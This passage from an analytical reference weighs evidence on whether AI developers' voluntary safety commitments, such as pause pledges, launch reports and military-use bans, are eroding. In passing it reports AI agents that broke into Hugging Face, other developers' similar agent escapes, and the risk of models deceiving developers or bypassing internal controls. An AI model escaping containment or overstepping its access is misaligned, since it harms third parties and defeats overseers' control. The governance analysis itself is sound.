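| Staff | In part, since they carry it out | That people inside the company still measure it against the promise | Fear of dismissal, a financial stake in the company |
| Governments | No, but they can make it law | That a breach may have legal or political consequences | They also buy AI and want their own industry to win |
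| Customers and investors | No | That a breach costs the company money | Price, performance and expected profits |
| Campaigners and academics | No | That an outside audience still holds the expectation | Some would object to almost any developer |

None of these groups can formally hold a company to its word. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI against standards from political theory and gives voluntary commitments the lowest grade, "failing", for accountability. Rost writes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Journalists did object, so the claim holds only for bodies with some authority. The ratings are also one analyst's judgment. But they explain why reactions to a broken promise have to work indirectly, through a company's reputation,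 recruitment and sales, and through legislation.

### The July 2026 index

The broadest assessment of the companies' promises in 2026 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts were the AI researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

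| Company | Overall grade (score) | Previous edition | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

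The institute gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text. The C fits the institute's published scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3.

The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. The companies' own texts, compared earlier, largely support this. Yet the grades hardly reflect these changes. Anthropic got the same C+ in December 2025, two months before it dropped its unilateral pause, and in July it still had the highest grade for its safety framework. The reviewers praised its detailed definitions and outside reviews, which presumably made up for the dropped pledge.

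Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised an objection to the panel. The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, share its concerns. A panel with more sceptics would probably have graded more generously, especially on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. The objection doesn't affect the finding about pauses, because anyone can check that against the frameworks. But it does limit what the condemnation proves, since people who wanted strict commitments before 2026 could be expected to still want them.

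Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about some grades, such as those for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral also said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors," what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This comes close to a validity dispute, because it questions whether developers should make such decisions at all.

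Whether companies answer the survey is a small sign of how accountable they feel to outsiders. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had little or no interest at first and that their responses now show they care, though he has an obvious motive to say so. xAI had answered before but did not this time.

### Imitation or a shared cause

When four companies weaken the same kind of promise, they may be copying one another, or each may be responding separately to the same competition. The order of events helps to distinguish the two. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", a view that the institute's summary attributes to "reviewers" in general. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reworded their commitments in 2025, so Anthropic's revision of February 2026 cannot have caused either change. Only Meta's change, also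 from 2026, could have followed Anthropic's example. The reviewer may have meant that frameworks in general lost credibility when the company with the plainest promise gave it up, which is plausible but doesn't imply that others copied Anthropic.

Rost writes that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. This is a reason to expect imitation, but Rost doesn't document a case of it. A company citing a rival's change to explain its own would be better evidence. OpenAI's framework could eventually provide this, because OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly any safeguard it relaxes in response to a competitor's release. If it does so and names the competitor, readers won't have to infer imitation from dates.

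Good practice can spread too. After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). None of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in first. But Anthropic and Meta also came forward, which suggests that all three developers thought outsiders ought to know, or expected trouble if they found out later.

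### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company courts investors, employees and the public with its safety branding, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

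*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges that the center made when it announced the statement: Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents it to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic had openly defended the February change at length, so the word "quietly" is unfair when applied to the pause commitments. It better fits the many smaller changes that Anthropic's account of the revision didn't clearly identify.

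The signatories are an unusual mixture. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. So did Christopher Kutz, the scholar who had judged that the American norm against torture was probably dead. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

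Varied support usually makes a norm more robust, as Simmons and Jo argued, but only if the supporters want the same thing. Verdon presumably does not think developers should pause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagree on almost everything but see the danger of a company convinced that "its own dominance is the greater good". The statement is good evidence of broad distrust of Anthropic but much weaker evidence of broad support for pause commitments.

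The statement is also not independent of the July index. Tegmark and Krueger signed it, as did Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. Counting the index and the statement as separate condemnations would count some people twice. None of the roughly ninety signatories named on the website gives a leading AI developer, the kind of company the norm binds, as a current employer.

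Some critics think the commitment was never strong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic's policy always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products. She thinks the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, February's change revealed an attitude Anthropic already had. Her view is hard to reconcile with the protections Anthropic built under the old policy, but it fits some of the commercial explanations its executives gave.

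Investors do not seem to have minded. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the largest share offering ever. Anthropic announced its release pause twelve days after the statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the statement influenced the decision.

### Whether staff can object

Staff often see a promise weakening before anyone else does. PBS (2026) reported that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Resigning in protest is a greater sacrifice than signing a petition. But his statement is one person's judgment of the companies' priorities, and it doesn't identify a particular promise.

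OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is more important and harder to interpret. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quoted a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI repeated the accusation on 9 October, after the researchers published a letter. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further detail about what the three had done.

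Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni give a different account of their firings. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

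In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They worry that those norms are shifting and that former colleagues no longer know what they may say. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press.

The accounts are partly compatible. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential material, and a researcher may break its rules while trying in good faith to do safety work. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, and the researchers say that behaviour considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the rules and the messages, so they can't conclude from the case that OpenAI punishes dissent, or from OpenAI's denial that staff can object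 safely.

It makes the later behaviour of OpenAI's staff harder to interpret. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. If far fewer sign the next petition, those who don't sign may have changed their minds, or they may be afraid. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by publishing what its researchers are allowed to tell an outside evaluator.

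Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already questioned the evaluators' access in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, which cited press reports that the company had dictated the terms of the investigation and released data on only one week of the agents' operation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the dismissals, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. The second request would in effect have turned a discretionary delay into a commitment. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, weeks before the deadline for hiring the outside auditor it had promised in the September accord.

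### Bans on military use

Company bans on military use may have eroded completely. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military applications but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026.

OpenAI moved first, in January 2024, when it deleted "military and warfare" from the list of uses its policy prohibited. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, and in the same week Anthropic announced it would supply its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in early 2025. By then the four companies had joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships.

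The companies gave different reasons. OpenAI described its rewritten policy as clearer and said that some national security work fitted its mission. Google cited competition and geopolitics. Mistral presents its defence work as a matter of European sovereignty and says it is not responsible for how customers use its technology. xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", which is the most open rejection of the idea that developers should set their own limits.

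The sequence looks like imitation, particularly the two announcements in one week, but the four companies could have reached the same result independently because they all faced the same customer, which had a large budget and a growing interest in AI. It is also uncertain whether the bans were ever a shared norm, since each company wrote its own and none of the joint promises since 2023 covers the subject.

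Departures from the bans have clearly spread. The companies treat defence contracts as ordinary business, but outsiders still see them as departures. The institute added an indicator on military use to its index only in this edition, and Tegmark told Axios about the old prohibitions, "Boy oh boy has that changed." The institute's reviewers also mention dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts, but this has not brought back the pledge that Google's staff won in 2018. The general ban no longer restrains developers, though that alone doesn't show that abandoning it was wrong.

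At least one company, Anthropic, kept its narrower limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is among the strongest evidence in the field that a voluntary limit still binds a company, because Anthropic kept its limits even though doing so was expensive and the customer was pressing it to drop them.

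The limit is narrow, however. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. A company that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't easily tell whether the customer respected its limits. Criticism also hasn't been proportional to how far each company retreated. The index reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although Anthropic had kept more limits than xAI ever accepted.

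OpenAI deleted its general ban on military work about thirteen months before Google did. The rewording of pause commitments took a similar time, from OpenAI's revision in April 2025 to Anthropic's in February 2026. No company in the group has restored its military ban, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models within a year of Anthropic's revision. The expectation that developers should sometimes stop has therefore weakened less than the expectation that they should stay out of defence.

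### Asking for a law instead

Several companies that weakened their own promises have since asked for rules that would bind everyone. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said that he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. None of them committed to going first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In the institute's online summary, Krueger still called the gestures welcome. In November, Anthropic went first on a small scale, without waiting for the conditions to be met.

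OpenAI made a more specific request to California on 21 August, when it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed before it passed. Constantin writes that no other major developer had called for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

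OpenAI's request would have closed the gap in the law that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. But OpenAI defined the incidents it covered narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that deceived its developers or sabotaged research inside the company might not qualify. Competitors would also have to take on the new duties, so asking for them puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than adopting them alone would.

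Support for a law can replace a voluntary promise if the law would cover the same conduct. The law OpenAI requested would not replace its pause commitment. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but, as Rost notes, gives nobody authority over deployment. The amendments would add monitoring, whereas OpenAI had loosened its rules on when to hold a model back. Amodei's proposed law comes closer because it includes control over the pace of frontier development. However, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Checking this accusation requires comparing the amendments Anthropic asked for with the final text of each bill, because a company can support a law in general and still weaken the clause that would restrict it most.

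The other difficulty is the period before a law takes effect. A company that says only governments can solve the problem has a reason to do nothing until they act, which may take years or never happen. Its support for a law becomes an excuse if it drops its old promise immediately and accepts no other commitment in the meantime. OpenAI can monitor its models during training and report every incident of the kind it described to California without waiting for an amendment. If it publicly promises to do both now, and keeps that promise even when a report would be embarrassing, its request for a law will deserve more credit.

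## Weighing the evidence together

OpenAI's request for a stricter law would make sense whether the company wants to keep its old promise or drop it. Much of the evidence about safety commitments is ambiguous in this way. Lesch and Zimmermann note that researchers who study norms among states often combine several measures of robustness. But combining measures helps only if some of them would look different under a different explanation.

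### Three explanations side by side

Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) warns that they tend to settle on the explanation they already suspect and then look for facts that fit it. They usually find plenty, and fail to notice that most of these facts fit the rival explanations too. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and compares it with every explanation before judging any explanation as a whole.

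For a company that has departed from a safety promise, the three explanations predict the following.

| | Isolated breach | Legitimate revision | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | The wording stays the same, or the company tightens it to prevent a repeat | The company lists what it changed, and the new rule serves the old purpose about as well | Each version demands less, or the wording stays and nobody applies it |
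| **Conduct** | The company keeps the promise the next time it falls due | The company keeps the new rule even when that is expensive | Lapses recur, exceptions widen, or the company loosens the new rule once it starts to bind |
| **Reasons** | The company admits a failure and describes the repair | The company cites new evidence, and follows it where it points to stricter rules too | The company denies the duty, or gives an excuse that would cover every later case |
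| **Reactions** | Rivals and staff call it a failure, and the company accepts this | Critics argue about details but agree that the new rule does the same job | Rivals drop the same promise, and few people still call it a departure |

Each column has to be a definite explanation, because "not erosion" predicts nothing in particular. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) illustrates this with a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a deleted promise is strong evidence against an isolated breach, but it does little to distinguish erosion from a legitimate revision.

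Reactions to a breach are unusual evidence because they can also affect whether the commitment weakens. Postema (2022), in *Constitutional Norms*, argues that the effect of departing from politicians' unwritten rules depends on how seriously the participants take responsibility for their practice. Onderco, a political scientist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, likewise finds that disputes over deviant behaviour can reaffirm a norm as well as challenge it. Critics who treat a late safety report as a failure may therefore help keep it an isolated breach.

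A company's legitimate revision may still weaken the industry's norm, so an observer has to go through the table separately for the company and the industry, and do this for each commitment. A fourth possibility is that the promise never influenced the company at all, which an observer can establish only with a record from before the first lapse.

### Signs that fit more than one explanation

Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness. A first missed report is weak evidence in this sense because it fits an isolated breach and the beginning of erosion equally well. If the company soon publishes a better rule, the missed report will also fit a legitimate revision.

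A company's general statements about safety are even less useful. In Heuer's worked example, the question is whether Iraq would retaliate for the United States' 1993 bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might have announced retaliation and done nothing, or the reverse. Under all three explanations, a company would probably say it remains committed to safety.

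Other signs that do little to distinguish between the explanations include a clean record on a pause commitment that no model has yet triggered, on-time reports that the law now requires, and criticism from people who have always wanted stricter rules. A change in wording is consistent with both revision and erosion, and Stelling and colleagues add that this ambiguity may matter most when the change comes close to a high-stakes release.

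Heuer advises analysts to concentrate on evidence that contradicts an explanation, since almost any reasonable explanation has many facts in its favour. A second lapse with the same excuse is strong evidence against an isolated breach. A legitimate revision becomes hard to believe if the company loosens the new rule as soon as it has to follow it. Erosion is least plausible when a company keeps its promise even though breaking it would be profitable, as Anthropic did when it lost a Pentagon contract over its limits on military use.

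### How many lapses are too many

Simmons and Jo agree with the political scientist Richard Price that no quantitative rule determines how much practice, among how many states, makes a norm settled. Nor does any such rule determine how many lapses by a company show that its commitment is weakening. Arithmetic can at least show whether a run of lapses is longer than chance would explain.

The following calculation is this reference's own, and the company in it is invented. Suppose the company normally misses its safety report at one major release in ten, for reasons such as illness or a failed test server, and that one miss has no bearing on the next. Over eight releases, the chances are:

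- No misses: 0.9⁸ = 43.0%
- Exactly one miss: 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 38.3%
- Exactly two misses: 28 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶ = 14.9%

The 8 is the number of ways to pick one release out of eight, and the 28 is the number of ways to pick two. The three probabilities add up to 96.2%, which leaves a 3.8% chance of three or more misses. A company that misses three reports in eight releases has therefore either had quite unusual luck or changed in some way.

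The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Normal rate of misses | How the releases are related | Chance of three or more misses in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Independent | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | Independent | 3.8% |
| 1 in 5 | Independent | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | Four pairs, each missed or reported together | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | Two families of four, each missed or reported together | 19% |

Nobody has measured the normal rate for AI companies. The launch dates given earlier can't be used to estimate it, because that list begins with three releases chosen for being disputed. Rivals' current records are a poor substitute, since a company that misses a third of its reports will look normal if its competitors do the same. The company's own record from before the suspected decline is the best guide, though it will usually be short.

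Missed reports may be related, because companies often launch several models from one family and have the same people test them. If one overworked team delays the reports for a family of four models, that single delay produces four misses. When a company gives the same excuse for each miss, such as calling each model a preview, the run of misses is less surprising statistically but more worrying.

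Anyone who watches many companies will also see more unlucky runs. If twelve companies each independently miss one report in ten on average, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them will miss three or more reports in eight releases. A journalist who notices only that company will think it has changed.

The probability that the promise has eroded also depends on how likely the same record would be under erosion and how plausible erosion was beforehand, so the 3.8% does not imply a 96% chance of erosion. Suppose a company whose promise has eroded misses half its reports. It would miss exactly three in eight about 22% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the company with ordinary bad luck, so the record is 6.6 times as likely under erosion. An initial 10% probability of erosion would therefore rise to 42%, and an initial 50% to 87%.

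Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points, or reporting only the ratio and letting readers supply their own. Percy and Sandholtz found that international norms are resilient, which supports a low starting point, but a company can easily drop its own promise, which supports a higher one. Fairfield and Charman also warn that numbers assigned to such evidence are partly arbitrary, so the figures above are useful mainly for showing which assumptions two people disagree about.

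### What silence adds

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that a company has weakened a commitment. Zhu found that companies left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unannounced, by a strict standard that counts a partial announcement as none. An unannounced change is still probably a weakening, but mostly for reasons other than the lack of an announcement.

Knowing that a change was silent raises the probability that it was a weakening by less than five percentage points, according to this reference's own calculation from Zhu's counts. In the revisions for which companies published an account, they weakened or strengthened 241 existing commitments, and 187 of these changes (78%) were weakenings. Among these changes, 158 were silent, and 130 of those (82%) were weakenings.

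Weakenings outnumber strengthenings by about 3.5 to 1 among all these changes and by 4.6 to 1 among the silent ones. Silence shifts the odds only slightly because companies also made about half of the strengthenings silently. Even among the 83 fully announced changes, 57 (69%) were weakenings. Under the lenient standard, silence shifts the odds even less, since 61 of the 77 silent changes (79%) were weakenings.

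A silent change can also be a new commitment. With the 151 additions included, weakenings made up 48% of all material changes and 52% of the silent ones, so silence is about as poor an indicator of weakening as before.

Silence isn't a reliable sign of the most serious changes either. Companies didn't announce 53% of changes to what a test result obliges them to do, a category that includes pause commitments, compared with 78% of changes to internal governance. Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories, and some categories are small. But anyone who looked only for unannounced edits would miss open retreats such as Meta's decision to drop "Do not release".

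Finding out whether a commitment has weakened requires comparing its earlier and later texts. Silence is still worth recording because it helps explain an absence of criticism.

### Signs with a common cause

Even if text, conduct, reasons and reactions all point the same way, they often amount to little more than one piece of evidence. When a company revises its policy, it changes the text and publishes its reasons on the same day, its executives repeat those reasons in interviews, and commentators respond. All of this follows from a single decision. The company's conduct at the next release is much better evidence, because that decision does not fully determine it.

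Fairfield and Charman recommend asking how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. Suppose two signs are each three times as likely under erosion as under a legitimate revision, and the two explanations seemed equally plausible at first. If the signs are independent, the probability of erosion rises to 90%. If the second sign was bound to follow from the first, the probability stays at 75%. With four or five signs, wrongly treating them as independent can turn a reasonable suspicion into near certainty.

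Laws can also produce several signs at once. California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to publish reports on time, admit fewer lapses and rewrite promises they may not be able to keep. An observer who records better conduct, worse explanations and a weaker text in the same year might come up with a complicated account of the company's attitude, when the company was only responding to the law. Reactions overlap too, as the Future of Life Institute's index and the statement against Anthropic did.

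The most important common cause is competition. Four developers have weakened their pause commitments, but all face the same rivals and investors. Some have also tied their rules to one another's conduct.

An observer measuring how far the norm has weakened should count all four cases, because each has removed a restraint. But the four may be little more than one response to the same pressure, which would make them weak evidence that developers independently concluded that the duty is wrong. If the companies did give up the promise under shared pressure, they might also take it back together if a law or a joint agreement relieved that pressure.

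### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence an observer needs depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. A false alarm can punish the wrong company, because most of the evidence used in accusations comes from developers that report their own lapses. If reporting a lapse brings only bad publicity, a developer may not publish its next compliance review. A false alarm can also help cause the decline it wrongly reported, because companies have less reason to keep a promise they think everyone else has abandoned.

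Failing to notice that a commitment is weakening is usually worse when the commitment is to hold back dangerous models. A company can publish an overdue report, but it may not be able to undo the harm from a model it should have withheld. Legislators who find out too late that a commitment no longer constrains the company will also need months or years to replace it with legislation.

If a missed case of erosion does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, acting is worthwhile once the probability of erosion exceeds F ÷ (F + M). When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. When a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. The invented company with three missed reports has a 42% chance of erosion, which is below the first threshold but above the second, so two officials could agree on the evidence and still reasonably disagree about whether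 to act.

How much evidence an official needs also depends on the response. Asking a company to explain a missing report takes almost no effort, so a slight suspicion is enough. Hiring an outside reviewer or holding a legislative hearing requires stronger evidence, and passing a new law requires stronger evidence still. An official can take the easier steps before deciding whether the commitment is weakening or the breach was isolated, and the company's answers will often provide the missing evidence.

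### Four verdicts

The four cases below use evidence described earlier. Each verdict has its own confidence level, because a judgment about one company can be much firmer or much weaker than one about the industry.

| Case | Company level | Industry level | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's self-reported shortfalls in 2024 | Isolated breach in testing technique, legitimate revision of the testing interval (moderate confidence) | No sign of erosion (low confidence) | Company: an outside review finds the same testing techniques missing again. Industry: other developers use such lapses to justify weaker tests |
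| Safety reports at launch | Isolated breaches or limited exceptions at Google and OpenAI (moderate) and xAI (low) | The norm holds (moderate) | Company: its next flagship launches without a report. Industry: several developers exempt most of their releases |
| Pause commitments | Erosion of Anthropic's promise to pause alone (high) and of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's weaker versions (moderate) | Erosion of the duty to stop alone, but not of the duty to have adequate safeguards (moderate) | Company: it restores a binding limit that doesn't depend on rivals, and obeys it. Industry: most leading developers do the same |
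| Bans on military use | Erosion of the general bans at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (high), but not of Anthropic's narrower limits (moderate) | Erosion of the practice (high), though it may never have been a shared norm (low) | Company: it restores the ban and turns down a contract because of it. Industry: several competitors do so too |

Anthropic's shortfalls fit the first column of the table on conduct and reasons, since the company admitted them and changed how its staff ran the tests. Its reason for lengthening the interval between evaluations makes a legitimate revision the better explanation for the late ones. The main weakness of this assessment is that nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. There is little evidence about whether other companies have stopped checking their own compliance, because few developers publish reviews of it.

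The strongest evidence against erosion in launch reporting is that all three companies published reports on their next flagship models on time. Confidence is lower for xAI because it had the longest delay, followed by only one on-time report. Confidence in the verdict for the industry is only moderate because California's law could now hide a loss of voluntary commitment.

Pause commitments are the hardest case because the texts and the conduct support different conclusions. Zhu dates the first weakening of Anthropic's promise to October 2024, when, for the next danger level, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account of that revision didn't mention the change. But the interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards, and the policy still ruled out training or deploying dangerous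 models without adequate protection. Version 3.0 then openly removed the unilateral duty, along with a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances.

Anthropic's change to this promise does not fit the description of a legitimate revision well, because the new disclosure rules do not serve the old purpose of holding a model back. Its November pause shows that it will still stop when it chooses to, but it added no new duty to stop to the policy. Meta has a better argument for revision. It will now deploy a "high" risk model only with strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack and reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. This rule could serve the old purpose if Meta applies it strictly.

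Zimmermann and colleagues found that norms tend to weaken once challengers dispute their validity. Anthropic openly disputed the duty to pause unilaterally, which is a reason for pessimism at the industry level. The main reason to call the erosion partial is that OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026. That reason would be much weaker if outside evaluators found that Anthropic's pretraining delay had not changed the company's schedule.

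Military bans come closest to meeting both parts of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, since departures from them have spread and the companies no longer call them departures. The new policies do nothing to keep the companies' models out of war, as the bans were meant to, which counts against calling the change a legitimate revision in the sense used here. But several companies argued that national security mattered more than restraint, without ever claiming that restraint had no value. Onderco calls this a hierarchical dispute, one about which norm ranks higher. People who also rank national security higher can accept that the bans have eroded and still think the companies were right to drop them.
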